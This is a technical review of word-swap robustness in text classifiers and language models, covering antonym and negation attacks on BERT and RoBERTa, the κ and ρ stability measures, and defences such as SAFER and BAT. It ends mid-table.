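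All three networks used GloVe vectors, which place many opposites close together. Decomposable Attention, which never adjusts these vectors, was right on 46.2% of contradictions when the two words had a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, but on only 20.2% when it was above 0.9. ESIM adjusts them, and its accuracy depended on which word pairs were in its training data. It was right 40.2% of the time if a pair had never appeared in a training example labelled as a contradiction, 70.6% after one to four such examples and 98.5% after a hundred or more. ESIM seems to have learned opposites largely pair by pair, so a test made of common pairs would have overstated its ability to recognise them. BERT's pretraining covers far more text, so these error rates may not apply to it.

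### Antonym attacks on BERT and RoBERTa

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and on QQP, a set of Quora question pairs labeled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Their attack replaces one word with a WordNet antonym of the same part of speech and succeeds if the model's prediction stays the same. It skips neutral pairs in MNLI and non-duplicates in QQP because an antonym would often leave their true labels unchanged.

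In one MNLI example, the first sentence says that employers are still driving, and the second says that "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles". BERT gave entailment a probability of 99.3%. After the attack changed "Employers" to "employee", the second sentence was ungrammatical and no longer followed from the first, but the probability rose to 99.5%.

The attack succeeded on 57.5% of MNLI texts with BERT and 55.9% with RoBERTa. On QQP, it succeeded on 44.9% with BERT and 40.5% with RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues also attacked BERT on two other datasets, succeeding on 69.9% of texts in SNLI and 67.8% in MRPC, a smaller paraphrase dataset. They left out toxicity detection because adding toxic words could fool models almost every time, which left no trade-off to study.

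### What the 57.5% includes

Some of the unchanged predictions that the attack counts as successes were probably correct, because an antonym doesn't always change the true label. The true label is likely to stay the same more often in these cases than in antonym swaps generally, since a good model keeps its label exactly when the true label stays the same. In the earlier invented example of 400 antonym swaps, the true label stayed the same in 25% of all swaps but in 40% of those where the prediction didn't change.

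The search may also inflate the rate, because a single missed swap is enough for a text to count as a success. Chen and colleagues took their word ranking from TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues that tries words from most to least important and stops once the prediction changes. Chen and colleagues don't say whether their antonym search also stops at its first success. Stopping early would save time without changing which texts count as successes, so the stopping rule matters less than the number of swaps the search may try.

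The search order could make this worse. If the antonym of the top-ranked word changes the prediction, the search moves on to words that affect the prediction less. Replacing those words is more likely to leave the prediction unchanged, but it is also less likely to change the true label.

Another possible bias would make the reported success rate too low. Some texts contain no word with a WordNet antonym, so the attack can't succeed on them. The paper doesn't say whether they count in the denominator. If they did, and made up a fifth of the texts, the success rate on the rest would be about 72%.

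### How much a search can add

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) ran a similar attack on question answering about a passage. They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on SQuAD2.0, a dataset that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, which the model can mark as unanswerable. Their attack changes words in the question, which should usually make it unanswerable, and leaves the passage unchanged. The attack succeeds only if BERT gives the same answer with a higher probability than before, and it stops at the first success.

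For example, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack, with a probability of 98%. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, BERT still answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 99%.

Welbl and colleagues first replaced words with random words of the same part of speech. This attack succeeded on more than 60% of questions when they tried up to 32 candidates for a single replacement, and on up to 95% with larger searches. When they replaced names with others of the same type, such as one place for another, the attack succeeded on 34% of questions in the small search and 54.7% when they allowed up to six rounds of replacement with up to 256 random candidates in each.

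The researchers then read 100 successful attacks of each kind. Only 51% of the part-of-speech attacks were valid, meaning the new question made sense and BERT's old answer to it was wrong. The others had faulty grammar, made no sense ("Who built the monks?") or still had the same correct answer. Of the name attacks, 84% were valid, which suggests that BERT missed a real change of meaning in at least 46% of the questions attacked (0.547 × 0.84).

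Not all of these are strictly obstinate examples, because the attack also targeted questions that BERT had already answered wrongly. BERT's original answer exactly matched a correct one on only 56.4% of the questions where the attack succeeded, compared with 73.0% of the whole evaluation set.

Comparing BERT with RoBERTa helps show how much the search contributes. The attack with names succeeded on 34.5% of questions for RoBERTa. When the researchers searched for new attacks against BERT on those same questions, they succeeded on 90.7%, but only 17.5% of the altered questions found for RoBERTa also worked on BERT. BERT may have kept its answer on more of them but with a lower probability, which this attack doesn't count. Even so, most of the 90.7% seems to come from tailoring the swap to the model. Chen and colleagues' search had far fewer swaps to choose from, so it probably inflated their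 figures less.

### Why training on synonyms can increase misses

A common defence against synonym attacks is to train the model on texts with synonyms swapped in. Chen and colleagues tested one such method, SAFER, which randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms at each training step and keeps the original label. They compared it with A2T, which trains on altered texts that fool the model, and with two versions of their own method, BAT. Each cell gives the success rate of the antonym attack, then that of the synonym attack, in percent.

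| Training method | BERT, MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | BERT, QQP | RoBERTa, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5 / 36.6 | 55.9 / 30.9 | 44.9 / 21.2 | 40.5 / 18.9 |
| A2T | 56.5 / 21.7 | 56.8 / 19.8 | 36.3 / 14.7 | 42.4 / 13.0 |
| SAFER | 63.3 / 10.6 | 67.2 / 10.0 | 50.1 / 4.8 | 46.1 / 4.9 |
| BAT-Pairwise | 35.5 / 26.7 | 38.7 / 27.3 | 22.5 / 16.0 | 15.3 / 16.6 |
| BAT-Triplet | 34.3 / 25.7 | 33.0 / 27.5 | 16.2 / 15.7 | 13.0 / 16.9 |

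SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful and antonym attacks more successful in all four columns. On MNLI, the success rate of antonym attacks rose by 5.9 points for BERT and 11.3 for RoBERTa, well beyond the spread across three training runs.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between distance and label that Tramèr and colleagues described for images. Suppose "tedious" is at a distance of 0.04 from "gripping", as in the earlier invented vectors, and "absorbing" is at 0.10. Training that holds the label fixed within a distance of 0.03 covers neither word, so a swap to "absorbing" may still produce a fickle error. Any distance large enough to cover "absorbing" also covers "tedious", so extending it to 0.10 teaches the model to make an obstinate error.

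Flawed synonym lists may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues built the lists from each word's nearest neighbours in GloVe, with a minimum similarity of 0.8. If the lists included opposites that are close together in GloVe, such as "east" and "west", SAFER directly trained the models to keep their label when an opposite replaced a word. Chen and colleagues suggest that imperfect synonym swaps could cause the mismatch, but they didn't repeat the experiment with cleaner lists. Cleaner lists might have reduced the trade-off.

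Other results also suggest that the trade-off is not general. A2T lowered the success of synonym attacks on BERT without making antonym attacks more successful, and for RoBERTa it raised antonym success by only one or two points. SAFER raised BERT's antonym rate on SNLI by only 2.2 points. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negation instead of swapping antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. Smaller training batches made SAFER's models better against synonyms and worse against antonyms, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the synonym swaps.

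Some of SAFER's extra unchanged predictions may also be correct. Some antonym swaps preserve the true label, and a model that changes its label less readily will keep it on more of these swaps. Those correct predictions also count as successes for the attack.

### Training on both kinds of swap

BAT, short for Balanced Adversarial Training, tries to correct the distances themselves. For each training text x, it makes one version with synonyms, x_f, and one with antonyms, x_o, without checking whether either fools the model. It then compares the model's internal vectors for the three texts. The triplet version of BAT minimises

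L = −log f(y | x) + λ max(0, d(x, x_f) + m − d(x, x_o))

Here f(y | x) is the probability of the correct label y, so the first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, though the paper prints it without the minus sign. The distance d runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the second term, which penalises the model unless the antonym version is at least a margin m farther from the original than the synonym version is.

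Chen and colleagues got their best results with m = 1. If the synonym version is at a distance of 0.10 from the original and the antonym version is at 0.04, the penalty before weighting is 0.10 + 1 − 0.04 = 1.06. If training moves them to 0.05 and 0.80, the penalty falls to 0.25. It reaches zero only when the synonym version's vector points the same way as the original's and the antonym version is at the maximum distance.

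BAT-Pairwise penalizes the two distances separately by adding α d(x, x_f) + β max(0, m − d(x, x_o)), where α and β are weights. With a margin m of 1 and distances that never exceed 1, the max has no effect in either version. The triplet penalty then equals the pairwise penalty with equal weights, so it isn't surprising that the two versions often perform alike.

BAT-Triplet lowered the antonym success rate on MNLI to 34.3% for BERT and 33.0% for RoBERTa, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary texts. It also did better than ordinary training against synonyms, though much worse than SAFER. Training can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, at least compared with ordinary training.

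But BAT's training and the attack that tests it both use antonyms from WordNet. Part of the improvement may come from learning which pairs WordNet lists, as ESIM had learned opposites pair by pair. A better test would keep some antonym pairs out of training. BAT also pushes the antonym version away from the original whether or not the true label has changed. In the earlier weather example, it would push apart two versions with the same true label. This could create new fickle errors on antonym swaps, which Chen and colleagues would have missed because they looked for fickle errors only among synonym swaps.

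To defend BERT against the attack, Welbl and colleagues added questions with randomly swapped names to the training data and labelled them as having no answer. The attack's success rate fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, and from 51.7% to 20.7% with names that the training had not used. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 70.1% to 66.1% on answerable questions, while accuracy on unanswerable ones rose from 76.0% to 80.7%. Some of the improvement may simply reflect a greater tendency to give no answer.

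### Tests on newer encoders

Nobody seems to have published an antonym or negation test of ModernBERT. The nearest recent evidence is from older models and involves added negation, not word swaps. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports accuracy on sentence pairs with a negation added to the main verb of one or both sentences. On such pairs from MNLI, the smaller BERT scored 63.5%, compared with about 84% on ordinary MNLI texts in other studies, and the larger BERT did only slightly better, at 67.5%. On pairs from RTE, which has two labels, the smaller and larger models scored 52.7% and 53.4%, close to guessing.

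Further pretraining on a variant of next-sentence prediction raised the larger model's score on the RTE pairs to 78.9% but left it at 67.7% on the MNLI pairs, so success on one dataset is weak evidence that a model can handle negation in general.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) applies a contrastive method like BAT's to a stronger BERT-based encoder, using training examples of negation and hedging from large language models. It reports a large improvement on negation and competitive results on general benchmarks. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes test sentences for encoders by representing a sentence as a graph of its meaning and replacing one node with an antonym, which keeps the surrounding structure the same. A tester could use either approach on ModernBERT, with people checking the new labels.

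### The same failure in generative models

Larger models that generate text also miss reversals. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) took 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and had Claude Sonnet 4 change one pivotal word at a time, such as "max" to "min", up to ten times per problem. Six models from the first half of 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote programs for the altered problems. The researchers ran these programs on the original problems' tests and counted a failure as a sign that the model had adapted to the change. By that measure, the models adapted in 54% of cases.

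A program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any change, so the swaps account for only about 39 to 46 of the 54 percentage points. Ismailov and Asanova also acknowledge that some altered problems may still be compatible with the old tests, so a program could pass them and be correct. The changes were also cumulative. By the tenth, fewer than 30% of programs from most models still passed, so the share that adapted after a single swap was presumably well below 54%.

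The models may often leave their answers unchanged because they recognise a well-known problem. Even with 90% of a problem's words deleted, about 85% of programs still passed if the original function name remained. Replacing that name with a neutral one lowered the pass rate after word swaps from 46% to 34%. Model versions that reason step by step before answering were no better at detecting the swaps.

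Recent models still have this weakness. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models repeated their original answer to a negated question in 37% to 71% of cases. For example, they answered "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The study traced the models' handling of negation to components that suppress the original answer and promote another from the same category, such as "Paris". Its proposed remedy is a training objective that requires a larger shift in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer.

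A new word can affect a model even when the model's answer stays the same. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares the scores that models give to two possible answers, one correct for the plain prompt and the other for its negated version. Most models were almost always right on plain prompts and much worse on negated ones. But negation consistently shifted their scores towards the new correct answer, often by too little to change which answer scored higher. BERT may sometimes do the same, and a tester can check by recording the change in the logits. In the examples with "employee" and "Robert Oppenheimer", however, BERT became slightly more confident in its old answer.

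## How stable are labels when the new word is arbitrary?

An antonym test shows whether a model responds to a reversal of meaning. A tester can also replace a word with any other in the model's vocabulary, so that "gripping" might become "tedious", "absorbing", "municipal" or "Linux". This needs no dictionary and can cover every word in every position. But nobody can label millions of altered texts by hand, so the usual measures compare each new prediction with the original label, whether or not that label still applies.

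### Two measures, κ and ρ

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, defined two measures of this kind. They start from the texts that a classifier labels correctly. For each text and each vocabulary word, they replace the text's words with the vocabulary word, one at a time. The text–word pair counts as flipped if at least one of these replacements changes the prediction.

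- **κ(w)**, the flip capability of a word w, is the share of texts that w can flip.
- **ρ**, the classifier's robustness to single-word changes, is the share of text–word pairs that no placement flips.

In an invented example with three texts and four words, there are twelve pairs, of which three flip.

| | "tedious" | "never" | "municipal" | "corridor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | flip | flip | no flip | no flip |
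| Text B | no flip | flip | no flip | no flip |
| Text C | no flip | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| **κ** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the twelve pairs do not flip, so ρ = 9/12 = 0.75. The average κ is (1/3 + 2/3 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and the two numbers add up to one. This always holds, because κ is the share of flips in one column and the average over all columns is the share of flips in the whole table. For a vocabulary V of |V| words,

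ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w)

A pair counts as flipped if the label changes in even one of dozens of placements, so κ is not the chance that a random swap changes the label. Suppose the average κ is 16% and every text has 32 words. A random word in a random position then changes the label 0.5% of the time if each flipped pair flips in only one position, and 16% of the time if each flips in every position. The measures don't distinguish these cases or show whether the new word replaced the key token or an unimportant one.

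ρ also differs from an attack success rate. In the table, an attack could succeed on two texts out of three. If the same three flips were spread over all three texts, it could succeed on every text, but ρ would still be 0.75.

### Estimating ρ without trying every word

*Single Word Change is All You Need* restricts the vocabulary to about 20,000 words made up only of letters. Even so, replacing one word in a 43-word news item can produce 860,000 different texts. Xu and colleagues tried every replacement for one BERT model on two datasets, which took 720 seconds per news item and 415 seconds per film review.

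Their faster method predicts which swaps are likely to change the label and tries those first. It masks one position k of the text and runs the classifier once forwards and once backwards. This gives F, the probability of the correct label for the masked text, and g, the gradient of log F with respect to the mask's embedding. The estimated log probability after putting word w in that position is then

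u = log F + g · (e_w − e_mask)

where e_w and e_mask are the embeddings of the word and the mask, and the dot is the same product as in cosine similarity. This is a first-order estimate, because it assumes that log F changes along a straight line between the two embeddings. Suppose F is 0.70, g is (−0.5, 0.2) and the two embeddings differ by (2, 1). The product is −0.8, so u is −0.36 − 0.8 = −1.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.31. With two labels, this swap would probably change the prediction.

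Because g is the same for every word, one pair of passes per position covers the whole vocabulary. The method then sorts the swaps by u and runs the classifier on the most promising ones, stopping by default after 512 consecutive failures. A second round tries words that have already flipped many other texts with the same label, each in the position where its estimate is lowest. For film reviews, the whole procedure needs about 12,000 queries per text, compared with 640,000 for a full search of a 32-word review.

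The straight-line assumption is crude because a swap can move an embedding a long way. But a bad estimate can only make the method miss a flip, since it counts a flip only after the classifier confirms it. The estimated κ is therefore never higher than the true value, and the estimated ρ is never lower. If the method missed one of the three flips in the example, it would report a ρ of 10/12, or 0.83, instead of 0.75. For BERT, the estimated ρ was 91.5% on news and 86.4% on film reviews, while the full search gave 90.9% and 83.8%.

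### Measured values

Xu and colleagues estimated ρ for BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from it. *Single Word Change is All You Need* also gives results for RoBERTa in an appendix. Each cell shows ρ in percent, first on training texts and then on test texts.

| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG) | 91.5 / 90.1 | 91.7 / 91.6 | 91.7 / 92.8 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 86.4 / 77.2 | 85.6 / 72.7 | 87.6 / 79.0 |
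| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 74.7 / 76.6 | 75.8 / 74.3 | 76.1 / 78.8 |
| Hate speech | 72.6 / 71.4 | 73.8 / 72.9 | 73.1 / 72.7 |

Label stability depends much more on the dataset than on the model. BERT's ordinary accuracy is about 94% on both news and hate speech, but its ρ is about 19 points lower on hate speech. The hate-speech classifier isn't necessarily worse, because one abusive word can make a harmless post hateful, while one word rarely changes the topic of a news item.

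For the film reviews in MR, ρ is much lower on test texts than on training texts, possibly because the models are more confident about reviews they were trained on. The test figure better indicates how a model will behave on new text. The SST-2 row needs some caution because these models were unusually weak on that dataset. The RoBERTa model had an accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 94.0% for the one that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned.

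The full search also showed how κ varies between words. For BERT, 95% of vocabulary words could each flip at least 6.5% of news items and at least 12.4% of film reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 20 in all, could each flip 38.7% of news items and 49.4% of film reviews. These figures also appear to be minimums, since one of the top words could flip 49% of news items.

Xu and colleagues conclude that classifiers are extremely vulnerable to single-word changes, but the 95% figure may have a milder explanation. If a text depends on one key token, replacing it with almost any word removes the evidence for the label, so nearly every word in the vocabulary is counted as causing a flip. Many of the altered texts would then resemble the "municipal" review, which has no correct label. A tester could check this by masking each position in turn and counting how many texts flip without any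 new word.

The 49.4% figure for the top 0.1% of words is the share of film reviews that such a word can flip. Chandler (2025), in the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, instead writes that these words could account for almost half of all reversals. The average κ on film reviews is 16.2%, so even if the top 0.1% of words flipped every text, they would account for only about 0.6% of all flipped pairs (0.001/0.162).

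### Why a high ρ can hide errors

Like the flip rate, ρ counts every unchanged label as a success, so a classifier that always answers "positive" gets a perfect score. Suppose, for simplicity, that each text in the invented table has only one replaceable word. If Text A's flip on "tedious" was correct, and two of the nine unflipped pairs were reversals that the model missed, then the model was right on eight pairs, Text A's and seven of the unflipped ones, whereas ρ counts all nine unflipped pairs as successes.

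The words with the highest κ suggest that both kinds of flip occur. For news, seven of the top ten words were related to technology, and "Linux" alone could flip 49% of items. Putting "Linux" into a football report doesn't make it technology news, so these flips are almost certainly errors. *Single Word Change is All You Need* attributes them to a superficial correlation the classifier learned. Removing the top words from news items that contained them barely affected accuracy, so the classifier seldom relies on them to identify the correct topic, even though they can cause it to choose a wrong one.

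For film reviews, most of the top ten words were negative, such as "never". If "never" replaces "truly" in "The film is truly gripping", the review becomes negative and the model should change its label. The same high κ may therefore partly reflect correct behaviour on film reviews.

A perfect classifier would therefore have a ρ below 100% on film reviews. Suppose 5% of vocabulary words could each reverse the true label of 20% of reviews, and no other word could reverse any. A perfect classifier would flip on 1% of pairs and have a ρ of 99%. A classifier with a ρ of 99.8% would flip on 0.2% of pairs, so it would miss at least four fifths of the reversals.

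BERT reached exactly this ρ on film-review training texts after a defence that Xu and colleagues designed to raise it. They trained the model on texts with one word replaced and the original label kept. Some replacements were random, some were chosen to push the prediction towards an error, and some were words much more common in texts with a different label, which for a positive review would include words typical of negative ones. Accuracy hardly changed, and ρ on test texts rose from 77.2% to 83.1%. But such training may teach a model to ignore the change when "tedious" replaces "gripping", much as SAFER's synonym training made BERT miss more antonyms. The study reports no antonym test that would show whether it does.

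People checked a sample of 100 altered texts per dataset and agreed that the original label still applied in 87% of judgements on news and 93% on film reviews. These texts came from an attack that picks the most fluent and similar of up to 50 successful alterations. κ and ρ are calculated without this filter, so the share of flips that are errors could be much lower among the pairs they include.

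### Random words in random positions

A less strict measure, which *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) calls word label-sensitivity, averages over positions instead of taking the worst one. The tester replaces each word of a text in turn with ten random vocabulary words, records how often the predicted label changes, and averages over positions and texts. If a word flips the label of a 20-word sentence in only one position, that counts as a full flip in κ but only a twentieth of a flip in this average.

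On SST-2, RoBERTa was less sensitive to random word swaps and more accurate than small transformers and recurrent networks trained from scratch. Models that were more sensitive also tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. A model that often changes its label after random swaps may therefore have overfitted its training data, although the correlation doesn't prove it.

The evidence is mixed on whether the transformer design itself makes labels more stable. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* reports that transformers are less sensitive to random token changes than recurrent and other networks, in both vision and language tasks. The earlier study found no such advantage on two sentiment datasets when both kinds of model were trained from scratch. RoBERTa's stability there may come more from its pretraining.

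### Replacing half the words at random

Gupta and colleagues went further and altered texts so heavily that no label should be correct any more. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on several tasks and changed the inputs in nine ways, most of which reorder, delete or repeat words. The change closest to a word swap replaces half of the tokens with random tokens from the vocabulary. In tasks with two sentences, they changed only one.

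Crowd workers judged 100 altered sentences of each type, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, to check that the altered sentences were meaningless. They were told to call a sentence invalid only if it was both unnatural and incomprehensible, and the majority of three workers decided. These majorities rejected 91.2% of the sentences with random replacements and 7.8% of the ordinary ones.

RoBERTa often kept its label even when the new word was arbitrary. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched its earlier predictions, the percentage expected to match by chance, and its average confidence before and after the replacement, also in percent.

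| Dataset | Agreement | Chance | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 63.0 | 33.3 | 98.3 | 94.8 |
| QQP (Quora question pairs) | 69.9 | 50.0 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 78.1 | 50.0 | 99.8 | 99.2 |

On the Quora pairs, the model was slightly more confident about nonsense than about real questions. Some of these confident answers are defensible when the model keeps the label "not duplicates", since a garbled question is not a duplicate of an intelligible one. Gupta and colleagues hold that such pairs fall outside the task. The film reviews don't have a similarly defensible label, since neither "positive" nor "negative" suits a string of random tokens.

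People did much worse when asked to guess the original meaning. Across all nine types of alteration, they gave the correct label for 35% of MNLI items and 49% of film reviews, which is about chance. On unaltered items, they scored 77% and 83%.

The procedure replaced the half of the tokens it ranked least important and kept the rest, so these results do not show how RoBERTa responds when a key token changes. A model that relies on the retained tokens will probably give the same label. High agreement on these texts is therefore evidence that the model will assign labels to nonsense, but only weak evidence that its label would stay the same if the most important word changed.

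The ranking is also open to question. In one example, the review "old-form moviemaking at its best" became a string of fragments that did not include "best", the word most readers would call decisive. RoBERTa still rated it positive with a probability of 99.98%. In the printed formula, a token's score is the product of its embedding and the gradient of the loss, and higher scores mean greater importance. But to a first approximation, setting an embedding to zero changes the loss by minus this product. If the software follows the formula, tokens that support the correct label could rank near the bottom. Whether or not it does, a test of key tokens would have to replace them separately.

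Whether keeping the same label counts for or against a model depends on the test. On MNLI, agreement after random replacement was 56.5% for the smaller BERT, 59.8% for the larger BERT, and 63.0% and 64.2% for the two sizes of RoBERTa. Gupta and colleagues count RoBERTa's higher agreement against it. RoBERTa also kept its label more often than BERT on test texts in all four of Xu and colleagues' datasets, but there it received a higher robustness score for doing so.

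One remedy is to add an "invalid" label for meaningless text. When Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa with this label on examples of all nine alterations, it detected 97.1% of the meaningless MNLI items and 96.4% of the meaningless film reviews. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 1.9 and 1.3 points. Rejecting low-confidence predictions instead caught only 58.0% and 35.8% of the meaningless texts. However, a model trained only on random replacements detected 99.1% of such replacements but just 19.3% of texts with words deleted, so it had not learned to detect meaningless text in general.

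### Replacing every topic word in a medical abstract

Replacing words with random tokens usually makes a text unreadable, but a tester can keep it readable by drawing the new words from the right category. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*. They tested a classifier that identifies how a medical study was carried out, for example as a randomised trial or a cohort study. The classifier uses SPECTER2, an encoder for scientific papers, and can assign several of 61 labels to one article. The labels describe the method, so they should not depend on which disease or drug the article is about.

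Software identified terms for diseases, drugs, anatomy, genes, places and bodily processes. In the most severe test, it replaced all of them with different concepts of the same type, so "colorectal cancer" could become a late-stage bladder cancer. The researchers then added noise by randomly deleting, inserting or swapping words.

On 33,205 test articles, the classifier lost 25.4% of the labels it had previously assigned correctly. Its F1 score, which balances missed labels against wrongly assigned ones, fell from 0.668 to 0.573. The drop was especially large for randomised trials in humans (0.192), although abstracts often state that design outright. It was much smaller for cohort studies.

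Ming and colleagues used masked-entity training to make the model rely less on topics. In a random half of the training articles, they replaced each topic term with a marker for its type, such as "disorder" or "chemical". The share of lost labels fell to 20.6%, and the drop for randomised trials shrank to 0.101. Masking all the training articles worked less well, probably because it also removed useful information.

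A model can lose fewer labels simply by assigning more of them. On ordinary articles, the retrained model assigned more correct labels but also more wrong ones. On the altered articles, the share of its labels that were correct barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.7%, while its F1 score rose from 0.573 to 0.601, so most of the improvement seems real.

The 25.4% still overstates the effect of changing the topic. Random deletion can remove a word such as "randomised", so the text may no longer support the label. Ming and colleagues assumed that every label still applied and did not ask people to check. They also acknowledge that some topic information is legitimate evidence. The test changed many words per article but deliberately spared the terms that define a study's method, so it measures reliance on irrelevant words rather than the response to a changed key token.

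In *Detection and Classification of mental illnesses on social media using RoBERTa*, Murarka, Radhakrishnan and Ravichandran (2020) changed words that bear on the label. Their model classifies Reddit posts as showing one of five mental illnesses or none, and each post's label comes from the forum where it appeared. Wherever a post named its own forum's illness, as in "I'm definitely bipolar", they replaced the name with that of another illness chosen at random. Accuracy fell from 86% to 57%. The drop must have been larger among the posts that changed, since posts that never named the illness stayed the same.

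Deleting the name lowered accuracy to 74%, and replacing it with "illness" lowered it to 67%. Substituting a wrong name therefore reduced accuracy more than deleting the right one. But Murarka and colleagues kept the original label throughout. A person who reads "I'm definitely ADHD" might well choose ADHD, so some of the changed predictions counted as errors may have been correct.

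## How can a pretrained model be tested before fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model, so a swap test on a fine-tuned classifier can't separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned from the labelled examples. A tester can study pretraining alone by having the pretrained model fill in a blank, or by measuring how a word swap changes the model's internal vectors.

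### Classifying with a blank

A masked language model can already predict a hidden word, and a tester can use this to classify texts. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes the method. A template adds a phrase with one masked slot to the text, such as "It was ___" after a film review. Each class has a label word, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. The predicted class is the one whose label word is more probable in the slot.

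Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023), in *Zero-shot Approach to Overcome Perturbation Sensitivity of Prompts*, give the probability of a label y for a text x as

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · h) / Σ exp(w_y′ · h)

Here h is the model's final vector at the masked slot, w_y is the output vector of the label word for y, and the sum runs over all the label words. The result equals one label word's probability divided by the total probability of all the label words, so the rest of the vocabulary has no effect.

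The table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the method on the "gripping" review. Each cell gives the probabilities of the positive and negative label words, then the resulting probability of "positive".

| Template and label words | "gripping" | "tedious" | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was ___", great/terrible | 0.12 and 0.02: 86% | 0.06 and 0.04: 60% | Stays positive |
| "It was ___", good/bad | 0.10 and 0.05: 67% | 0.04 and 0.08: 33% | Becomes negative |
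| "The film was ___", great/terrible | 0.09 and 0.03: 75% | 0.03 and 0.04: 43% | Becomes negative |

The first row is an obstinate example and the other two are correct, but in all three the swap divides the odds of the positive word against the negative one by four (from 6 to 1.5 in the first row). The outcomes differ only because the model starts with a stronger preference for "great" in the first row. A tester should therefore report the change in the odds as well as the label, and choose several templates and pairs of label words before seeing any results.

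Real templates differ this much too. Chakraborty and colleagues tried "It was ___" and "The sentence was ___" on BERT without fine-tuning. On customer reviews, the larger BERT scored 72.6% with the first template and 56.6% with the second. About 64% of these reviews were positive, so always answering "positive" would have been more accurate than using the second template. If a model's label stays the same after a swap under such a template, the template may be the cause.

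Chakraborty and colleagues kept "great" and "terrible" as the label words throughout. According to Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, performance can vary significantly even between label words with similar meanings.

Word swaps can also help find a good template. Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the label word in sentences such as "battery life was great" with synonyms, with the opposite label word and with synonyms of that opposite. A template scored a point each time the label stayed the same after a synonym or changed after an opposite. On SST-2, the larger BERT's accuracy rose from 54.1% with "The sentence was ___" to 74.7% with the highest-scoring variant. A tester who picks a template this way needs different word pairs for the actual test, because the template was selected for doing well on the original pairs.

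Clavié and colleagues offer a version of ModernBERT with extra training on 20 million examples that have one-token answers. It classifies by predicting the masked token, so it needs no new layer for each task. But it is no longer a purely pretrained model, and they did not test it with word swaps.

### Ettinger's three tests

The best-known tests of pretrained BERT, from 2019, put the blank at the end of an ordinary sentence. *What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) took sentences from experiments on human readers and compared the probabilities BERT gave to good and bad completions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the good completion got the higher probability.

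| Test | Example of a correct preference | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of one category | "lipstick" over "mascara" and "bracelet" for something red that rubs off in a kiss | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| Exchanged roles | "served" more probable after "which customer the waitress had" than after "which waitress the customer had" | 75.0 | 86.4 |
| Plain statement | "bird" over "tree" after "A robin is a" | 100 | 100 |
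| Negated statement | "tree" over "bird" after "A robin is not a" | 0 | 0 |

Many of the correct preferences were slight. When Ettinger required a difference of more than 0.01 in probability, the larger BERT's score fell to 58.8% on categories and 43.2% on roles.

In the role test, Ettinger also replaced one of the two nouns with a generic word ("one" or "other") and checked whether the expected verb was among the model's top five predictions. For the larger BERT, this accuracy fell from 37.5% to 18.2% or 21.6%, depending on which noun was replaced. For the smaller BERT, it fell only from 27.3% to 26.1% or 22.7%, which suggests that the smaller model often relied on just one of the nouns.

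The zeros for negation depend on the kind of sentence. Ettinger added 16 items from another study, some designed to sound natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger BERT always preferred the true completion in the natural negated sentences and never did in the less natural ones, such as those about whether vitamins are "not very bad". Ettinger thinks this is probably because statements like the natural ones are more common in the training data. A swap test built from stilted sentences could therefore make a model look less sensitive than it is on ordinary text.

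### Negated facts and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested negation on a much larger scale in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They inserted a negation into each sentence in LAMA, a collection of facts with one word blanked out. The larger BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly".

Kassner and Schütze conclude that pretrained language models mostly ignore negation, but their results for BERT are less extreme. Depending on the set of facts, negation left the larger BERT's top prediction unchanged in 0.3% to 54.2% of cases, so the prediction changed in at least 45.8%, though the new one could still be false. They also compared how the model ranked its whole vocabulary. In most sets, replacing the subject (such as "Einstein" with "Newton") changed the ranking more than adding "not" did.

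Their second experiment put a misleading word before a sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which BERT completed with "talk". They used only facts that the larger BERT had completed correctly, so the figures below are error rates in percent.

| Word in front of "Munich is located in ___" | 386 birthplaces | 7,034 Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|
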